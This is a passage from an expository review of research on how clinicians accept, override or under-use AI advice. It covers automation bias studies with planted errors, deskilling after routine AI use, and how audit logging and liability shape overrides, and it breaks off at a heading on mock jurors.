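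Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to detect such knowledge from patients' outcomes. They studied 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals. A physician had to decide whether to admit or discharge each patient. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score to help them decide. It combines eight facts, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and any fainting, and uses the patient's sex to interpret one of the tests. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

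The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

The test begins by pairing patients who are identical on all nine facts, so no algorithm that uses only those facts can tell them apart. Suppose a physician admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of them had a bad outcome. Swapping her two decisions would make both wrong if she had admitted the patient with the bad outcome, and both right if she had admitted the other. A physician with no useful information beyond the nine facts would get such pairs right about half the time.

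In most pairs, a swap changes nothing, because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. To test whether this was luck, Alur and colleagues made 1,000 simulated datasets, swapping the decisions in each pair with a probability of one half. The physicians' actual decisions produced fewer errors than the simulated ones every time, which gives a p-value of about 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 simulations.

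In mathematical terms, the test looks for evidence against this statement:

**Y ⊥ Ŷ | X**

X stands for the nine facts, Ŷ for the physician's decision and Y for the patient's outcome. The statement means that once we know X, knowing the decision doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. The results are strong evidence against it. One possible reason is that emergency physicians can ask patients whether they take blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

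Yet the physicians made more errors than simple rules based on the score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Few hospitals would want the rule with the most correct decisions, because it would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. But admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught almost as many of these patients as the physicians did, with fewer unnecessary admissions.

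Clinicians can have valuable information and still be less accurate overall than the software. Suppose a score is right for 80 of 100 patients and a doctor deciding alone is right for 70. Five of the patients the score gets wrong take blood thinners, and the doctor knows this. If she overrides the score only for those five, 85 patients get the right decision, but if she overrides it whenever she disagrees, only 70 do.

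The study by Alur and colleagues is limited as evidence about overrides because it examined admission decisions without recording whether physicians saw the score or consciously rejected its advice. Admitted patients may also be more likely to receive a procedure than similar patients sent home, which would make admission look like a good prediction. This problem is probably smaller than usual because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on procedures, and the researchers could see later readmissions. They acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.

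Nine facts are also very little information by current standards. A model given the physician's notes might already account for the blood thinners, leaving the physician with less to add. The test would be hard to repeat with such a model, because the more facts it uses, the fewer identical patients there are to compare.

This difficulty appears even with nine facts. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical facts, most of which held only a handful of people. Researchers can show that physicians add information on average, but such small groups rarely show which patients benefit from it. The paper therefore combined patients who look alike to a family of simple prediction models, which reduced the 669 groups to seven, and physicians' decisions still added information. A hospital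 could use groups like these to decide when a physician should be able to depart from the score and when the score is the better guide.

### Disagreements caused by human error

When a human and an AI disagree about what a record contains, the human has often missed something. Poursoltan and colleagues cite *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) as a study in which humans were wrong in nearly half the disagreements. A language model assessed the records of 100 patients at the University of California San Diego to determine whether their care had met a national standard for treating sepsis, a judgement that takes 63 steps. Its result matched the hospital's official one in 90 cases. A physician who chairs the hospital's sepsis committee examined the other ten and found that the humans were wrong in four.

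In two of those cases, staff had overlooked a clear note that a doctor suspected infection, and in another they had missed a blood test result that indicated organ failure. The language model made different kinds of mistake. In one case, it confused radiotherapy to relieve symptoms with a decision to provide only comfort care.

"Nearly half" is accurate, but it means four out of ten, and with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The people who first read the records were contractors without clinical training, although nurses and a physician made later checks as part of the hospital's process. We can learn little from this result about doctors who reject advice about their own patients. It does show that a hospital could underrate an AI by marking it wrong whenever it disagrees with a person.

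A later trial by the same group illustrates this problem. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model agreed with expert reviewers in 92% of cases. The sample of 301 patients was about three times as large, but the experts' verdict was final, so the 92% can't show how often the experts were wrong. They were also checking the model's answers, so they may have overlooked some of its mistakes.

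Other studies of medical records also found human errors. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* compared models with a human consensus on a score that summarises a patient's other illnesses. The models and the consensus differed on about a quarter of records, and in roughly a third of those the model had correctly identified an illness that the humans had missed or misclassified. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, reviewers found errors in about 7.5% of the values that a radiotherapy department had routinely recorded.

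Treatment decisions are harder to judge because there may be no single right answer. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared an older language model with a tumour board, a group of specialists who plan cancer treatment together. ChatGPT-4 matched the board's decision in 76% of 101 cases, and an independent specialist did so in about 90%. The study used the board's decision as the reference standard, so it counted every disagreement against the model or the specialist and couldn't reveal a mistake by the board.

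*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared both the board's and the model's recommendations with written guidelines. In 17 of 30 cases, both followed the guidelines completely. The model was more likely to depart from them when the board did, which suggests that these patients were complicated or that doctors had a real choice. The model seriously departed from the guidelines in only one case where the board had followed them fully. The board was probably right in that case, but in many of the others it may make little sense to call either side wrong.

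Researchers can also ask clinicians to reconsider. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in tumour boards, describes a study in which a board reviewed the colon cancer cases where it had disagreed with an AI, this time with the AI's recommendation in view. The board changed its mind in about half of them. The AI may have recommended good treatments the board had missed, or the specialists may have given its advice too much weight. A fairer test would show the AI's recommendation to a second board as one of two unlabelled options, so that its members couldn't defer to the AI.

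### Clinicians alone, AI alone and both together

A study can better separate these possibilities when it has a reference standard and tests clinicians both with and without the AI. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Each clinician diagnosed 100 eardrum images as showing a long-term infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a different order with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI alone was right on 95 of the images.

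| Group | Correct alone | Correct with AI | First diagnosis differed from AI's | AI's diagnosis rejected | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 76 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| 5 senior trainees | 65.0% | 93.8% | 187 | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| 5 junior trainees | 54.4% | 86.6% | 236 | 48 | 8 (17%) |

The AI helped every group, but all of them still did worse than the AI alone. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 95.9% of those cases. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

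The published totals also show that the AI was right in at least 55 of the 104 readings in which clinicians rejected its diagnosis. It got five images wrong, so the 13 clinicians received wrong advice in 65 readings. They switched to the wrong diagnosis in 16 of these and correctly rejected it in 33, which leaves 16 others. Even if they rejected the AI's diagnosis in all of those too, it was right in the remaining 55 rejections. Rejecting its diagnosis therefore caused at least 55 errors and prevented 33. If the clinicians had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in 1,235 readings instead of 1,171.

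Professors and senior trainees were right far more often than junior trainees when they rejected the AI's diagnosis, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. A department that gave its professors the final say in every disagreement would have lost some of the AI's benefit.

Yi and colleagues used only images on which two ear specialists had independently agreed, which probably favoured the AI by removing many of the hardest cases. Some changes of diagnosis had nothing to do with the AI's advice. In 33 readings, clinicians replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong one even though the AI agreed with the correct one. The researchers think this reflects ordinary inconsistency over three months. Some of the improvement with AI could also have come from learning between the sessions, because everyone worked without the AI first.

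Most importantly, the clinicians in the ear study had only a still image. They couldn't ask about pain or hearing loss, or move the camera for a better view. In the bleeding study, physicians probably did well with seemingly identical patients because they knew things that the score left out. Clinicians in the ear study had almost none of that knowledge, so the study mainly compared how well people and software interpret the same picture. Its results apply best to tasks like reading a scan without the patient's history, and less well to decisions at the bedside.

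The Kenyan trial of a language model in primary care came closer to bedside conditions. Clinical officers had the patient in front of them, while the AI tool had only their notes. Experts approved of the advice in most of the red alerts they examined, but of fewer than a third of the officers' responses. This is almost the reverse of the Seoul drug alerts, where the advice was usually irrelevant and the physicians' responses were usually sound. But an expert working from the notes could not credit an officer for anything she noticed but didn't write down. Researchers could look for such unrecorded knowledge by pairing patients with near-identical notes and advice, as Alur and colleagues paired patients with identical scores. They would need many more patients than the trial had, because treatment failed for only about 2% and few pairs would contain one patient who recovered and one who didn't.

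## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Studies report that clinicians accept wrong advice anywhere from 7% to about 90% of the time. In most studies, researchers deliberately include false recommendations, so they know which advice is wrong, and record how clinicians respond. Clinicians behave differently on different tasks, but much of the range comes from differences in how researchers count.

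### Mammograms with false ratings

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. According to Sánchez, the first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that in this study, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the AI was right to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

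The radiologists never rated the images without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the 60-point fall was due to wrong advice. Some of it may reflect right advice raising their accuracy. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time alone, right advice added 15 points and wrong advice took away 45. A 45-point loss would still be large, and even specialists with long experience gave wrong ratings to more than half of the falsely labelled images.

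### A language model with planted errors

A language model gives doctors a written argument instead of a single rating, so they have more to check and more that could persuade them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The trial gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. A summary in NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant.

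Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant belonged to scored the reasoning. Participants given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

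These averages cover all six cases, but the model's advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points on the flawed cases, compared with 14 across all six. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger still, because consulting the model was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

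The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice but not that it is worse than no advice. It also doesn't report how often physicians adopted the errors planted in the advice. Some physicians who misdiagnosed a case after receiving flawed advice may have reached a different wrong diagnosis on their own.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher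 than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, so the improvement may have come more from a second opinion than from greater vigilance. The traffic light would fail if all three models made the same mistake as the first, and a false green light could lead physicians to check even less.

### Right answers that pathologists abandoned

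Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with a working AI's estimate on the screen. In 67 of the 560 aided readings, the expert switched to the other side of the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The study's automation bias rate is therefore 38 out of 560, or about 7%.

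The AI still made the estimates more accurate overall. Their average distance from the truth fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Even when the average improves, an AI can push some estimates across an important threshold.

The AI mostly moved experts only part of the way toward its estimate. A statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's. For example, if a pathologist would have estimated 30% and the AI estimates 18%, she might settle on 24%. A log might record this as an override because she didn't adopt the AI's figure, even though the AI has moved her estimate below the threshold and the sample no longer seems to qualify for sequencing.

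The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. People who judge the same image twice, weeks apart, sometimes give different answers anyway, as some clinicians did in the ear study in Seoul.

### Dermatologists who ignored the AI

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found much less influence. Between June and September 2023, 223 dermatologists, recruited mainly through a German professional association, classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They first answered by moving a slider, then saw the AI's answer and could move the slider again. The researchers told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five randomly chosen images.

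The dermatologists gave their second answer moments after the first, so ordinary inconsistency hardly affected the results. When the first answer was right and the AI agreed, dermatologists changed it in only six of 2,853 readings. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate an error rate in several ways.

| What the researchers might count | Readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers after wrong advice | 625 of 1,115 | 56% |
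| Right first answers abandoned after wrong advice | 82 of 569 | 14% |
| The same 82, as a share of all wrong advice | 82 of 1,115 | 7% |
| The same 82, as a share of all readings | 82 of 5,352 | 1.5% |

The 56% roughly measures over-reliance, if that means any acceptance of wrong advice, but most of these dermatologists were wrong before they saw the AI's answer. The figure also includes some who never agreed with the AI, because Küper and colleagues counted undecided answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. The 1.5% uses the same denominator as the pathologists' 7%, so by that measure the pathologists gave up right answers more than four times as often.

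The dermatologists' larger problem was under-reliance on the AI. In 1,384 readings, their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and they corrected their answer in only 139 (10%) of these. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about 15 times as often as they abandoned a correct one because of wrong advice. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65% after they saw the AI's advice, while copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

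Several features of the experiment could have kept reliance low. Participants had already committed to an answer and had to move the slider again to change it. They were unpaid, and no patient depended on the result. They also knew the AI was 80% accurate, so anyone who believed they were more accurate than that had a reason to ignore it, even though the average dermatologist scored well below 80% on these images.

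General practitioners behaved very differently on a similar task. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the AI was wrong, only about 10% correctly disagreed with its diagnosis. GPs who knew more dermatology did better. The two studies differed in more than the participants' specialty, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from expertise.

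Clinicians also under-rely on AI outside dermatology. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently missed most of the benefit it could have given them, so a hospital that responded to the Pakistani trial by telling doctors to trust language models less could make some decisions worse.

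### Physicians who saw contrary evidence

In most of these experiments, clinicians don't learn how their decisions turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would stop believing an AI after seeing that it was wrong. The final samples were 105 self-described physicians in one experiment and 118 in another.

Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the screen immediately showed whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without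 it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients, as judged by physicians | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients, as judged by physicians | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness in both groups | 50 | 0 |

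After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. They still rated it more effective in the group that the AI had favoured, and in the second experiment they rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the false labels look true. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. The difference arises only because more of the first group received the drug. The AI's labels would appear correct to a physician who counted recoveries without comparing treated and untreated patients. This small feedback loop misled people, and the same kind of loop can mislead a retrained model.

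That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, in which about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. Physicians left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen 13 of them recover, but they didn't use this evidence that the drug was useless.

Vinas and colleagues offer another interpretation, that deferring to the AI's label was a reasonable way to start. Doctors learn to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these participants knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had been tested. Deferring is harder to defend after 60 patients, especially when judging how well the drug worked. But real doctors would also have histories, examinations and colleagues to consult, and the researchers advise caution in applying the results to practice.

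### Drafts sent with errors

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. Together, these figures imply that only about 20 physicians took part, so the true miss rate could be quite different.

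*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, however, found that clinicians in pilot programmes in real clinics used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. This lowers the number of errors that reach patients. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians miss two-thirds of them. If they used every draft, about 33 of every 1,000 messages would go out with an error from the software. If they used a fifth of the drafts, about seven would.

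An edited draft may still contain the error. According to the review, drafts were generally longer than messages clinicians wrote themselves, so many edits may have been cuts. Someone would have to compare the edited message with the patient's record to find out whether the dangerous part was gone.

Careful review can remove most errors from drafted text. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

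### Experience and confidence

Experience usually offers some protection against wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study lost fewer points of accuracy than the least experienced, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists gave the AI's advice less weight. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

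But clinicians who rely on the AI less don't necessarily judge its advice better. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists were better at keeping their right answers when the AI was wrong, but worse at correcting their own errors when it was right. The AI improved accuracy only slightly, and by about the same amount, for dermatologists with more than five years of experience and those with five years or less.

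Some of the starkest comparisons are based on very few decisions. In Leroy, Lee and colleagues' *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians read children's records with software that suggested whether each child had autism. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians.

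Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. If a hospital asks clinicians how sure they are after they have seen the advice, it might therefore mistake the AI's influence for the clinicians' own certainty.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The pathologists abandoned a right classification in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. However, they moved further towards the AI's figure with the countdown, by an average of 54% of the distance compared with 48%. When they abandoned a right classification, their new answers were also further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

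The study had 19 cases in each condition, so it could easily have missed a difference in frequency. It also reports the size of the mistakes without a significance test. A countdown is a crude model of time pressure in a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from a long queue of patients and a doctor can choose which ones to hurry.

### Difficulty of checking and explanations

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people who were not clinicians reviewed an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The ease of clicking "accept" may therefore affect how often clinicians accept wrong advice as much as any of their personal traits. According to the report, automation bias also seems to vary with accountability. One radiology experiment has tested this by varying whether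 the AI's result would be saved in the patient's file.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations of AI advice don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists could see which cells the AI had counted as tumour cells, and they still abandoned 38 correct classifications. A fluent argument that a clinician can't verify may only make the advice more convincing. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something she can check quickly, such as a blood test result.

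Some of this deference is to advice in general rather than to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it carried an AI label. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Clinicians might make much the same errors if the wrong advice came from a colleague instead of software.

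### How often the advice is wrong

Clinicians have more reason to doubt an AI's next recommendation as they notice more of its errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with 11 wrong recommendations and ten right ones. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points, which made errors easy to notice.

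Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They trusted the wrong advice less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted it anyway. Trust fell slightly during the session in one of the two sets of cases but not the other. The researchers didn't verify participants' credentials, and they counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

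Warnings about errors may help when people can't see the errors for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified imaginary tissue samples. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but only the first draws attention to the errors. The warning about errors made students less likely to take on the AI's bias. Students looking at coloured cells are very different from clinicians, though, and a warning that a doctor sees every day may soon lose its effect.

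### From the laboratory to the ward

A rate from one of these experiments can give the wrong idea of what would happen in a hospital. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, following every recommendation would have produced the wrong response 52% of the time. The participants gave the wrong response 34% of the time, so their scepticism helped. If they behaved the same way with software that was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, they would accept 25 wrong recommendations and reject about 156 right ones. Their error rate would be 18%, compared with 5% if they followed every recommendation.

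Clinicians probably wouldn't behave the same way, because people who rarely see an error tend to check less. If they accepted 80% of the wrong advice instead of half, 40 of every 1,000 decisions would follow a wrong recommendation, compared with 262 in the experiment. The share of wrong advice that clinicians accept can therefore rise while the number of patients affected falls. A hospital needs both figures, and an experiment with many planted errors gives a poor estimate of either.

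Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Küper and colleagues chose the images for their wrong advice at random, so some were probably easy. Real software tends to fail on difficult cases, where clinicians are more likely to be wrong as well. They might agree with more of the wrong advice in those cases, but fewer of them would have been right without it. Rosbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a working AI that made its own mistakes.

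Evidence from practice is rarer and usually older. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a 20% error rate to about 25%, a much smaller effect than Dratsch's study found.

*Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots, exposing those given anti-clotting drugs to a risk of bleeding.

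The experiments could measure responses to wrong advice only because researchers recorded several things that hospitals normally don't.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | What it recorded that an ordinary log would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after ten correct | The right rating for every image |
| Trial in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | Scored reasoning, and a similar group with unaltered advice |
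| Rosbach and colleagues | About half the estimates had substantial errors | An unaided estimate and the true percentage |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | An answer before the advice, and the right diagnosis |
| Vinas and colleagues | The labels had no value | The drug's true effect, and what physicians believed about it |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | The right response, and trust in each recommendation |

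### Loss of skill

Even a hospital that recorded its clinicians' unaided judgement before buying the software couldn't rely on that record indefinitely, because the clinicians' skills may change. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% afterwards.

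van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. The proposed explanation is that people who wait for a suggestion get less practice at searching and forming their own hypotheses, and that trainees may never develop those skills. Sánchez is more cautious and treats the result as a reason for further research. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI could account for some of the fall. Sánchez's reading seems right, although a drop of about a fifth is large enough to take seriously.

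Doctors can lose skill even as the software improves care while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients are at risk when the software is unavailable or misses something and the doctor no longer searches as well as she used to.

Clinicians' loss of unaided skill also complicates the measurement of automation bias. Suppose clinicians working alone were right in 80 of 100 cases before a hospital introduced software that gets all 100 wrong. After two years of using it, they would be right in only 65 cases alone and 50 with the software's advice. Measured against the old baseline, the advice appears to mislead them in 30 cases. A new unaided test would show that it now misleads them in 15, and that they can no longer get the other 15 right alone.

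The hospital needs the new baseline to see what would happen if it switched the software off tomorrow, and the old one to get a better idea of what it has lost by introducing the software. Rising agreement in a log, like that of the trainees in the chest X-ray study, isn't enough to tell the two losses apart.

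## Does recording disagreement change clinicians' decisions?

A radiologist who knows that her hospital records every disagreement with the AI may decide differently as a result. She might check the scan more carefully, since she may have to justify her answer. She might also accept advice she doubts, because a lawyer could later use an override against her. The log can't show whether either has happened, because it contains no decisions that clinicians made without being recorded.

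### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program each time. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling eight normal X-rays abnormal and four cancers normal. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not. The labels were the same in both, and the order of these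 two sessions varied between radiologists. In the last session, the results would stay in the file and a box marked the suspicious area on each X-ray labelled abnormal.

One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the analysis covers five. The table shows their errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

| Session | Unneeded follow-up, normal X-rays labelled abnormal | Missed cancers, X-rays labelled normal |
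|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, which raised unneeded follow-up by 29 percentage points even when the radiologists expected the result not to be kept. Keeping the result added another 5.5 points (P = .03). Missed cancers also rose by 6.3 points when the result was kept, but that could easily be chance (P = .13).

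The radiologists correctly rejected the false alarms 19.5% of the time when they expected the result to disappear and 14.0% of the time when they expected it to stay. If that 5.5-point difference is real, keeping the result prevented more than a quarter of the justified overrides, and a hospital that studied its log would not know they were missing.

The experiment is too small to settle the question. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 readings per session, so the 5.5-point difference amounts to about two readings. In a simple comparison of counts, a difference that small would be far from significant, so the P value depends heavily on the statistical model. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 700 independent readings in each condition to detect such a difference reliably, though fewer would be enough if the same people read under both conditions.

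Bernstein and colleagues consider the artificial setting their most important limitation. The radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient could sue them. The effect might be larger in a hospital, where the legal risk is real, or smaller, because a busy doctor may never think about what the software stores. The researchers also varied only whether the AI's result would be saved, whereas an audit log saves the clinician's response too.

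Having the AI draw boxes around suspicious areas may have helped more than deleting its results did. When the results were kept, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with the boxes (P = .04). The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the abnormal X-rays and left more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

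Recording doesn't stop clinicians from overriding software in general, since logs at many hospitals show them dismissing most drug alerts. But a doctor who dismisses an irrelevant drug warning expects no harm and therefore no lawsuit. Any pressure that recording creates to accept a recommendation is probably strongest when a mistake could kill the patient, and hospitals most need to study disagreements in those cases.

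### What an override costs the clinician

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and finds what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor overrides the tool, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary and even harmful care, but the consequences fall mostly on the patient.

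Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 such cysts over her career and is right about 990 of them. If she overrides every flag, 990 patients avoid a needless biopsy and ten learn late that they have cancer. Any of those ten could sue, and the log would show that she had dismissed a correct warning. If she accepts every flag, 990 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, but few people sue over a biopsy that finds nothing. Accepting is legally safer for her even if overriding is better for her patients as a group.

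A doctor who accepts for this reason doesn't have automation bias, because she gives the advice no more weight than it deserves. Warning her about the AI's errors wouldn't help, since she already believes the AI is wrong. The log would record her acceptance in the same way as that of a colleague who never looked at the scan.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that asking clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to clinicians. Clinicians must then catch errors made by systems they can't inspect, when patient care already takes all the time and attention they have.

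### How mock jurors judge an override

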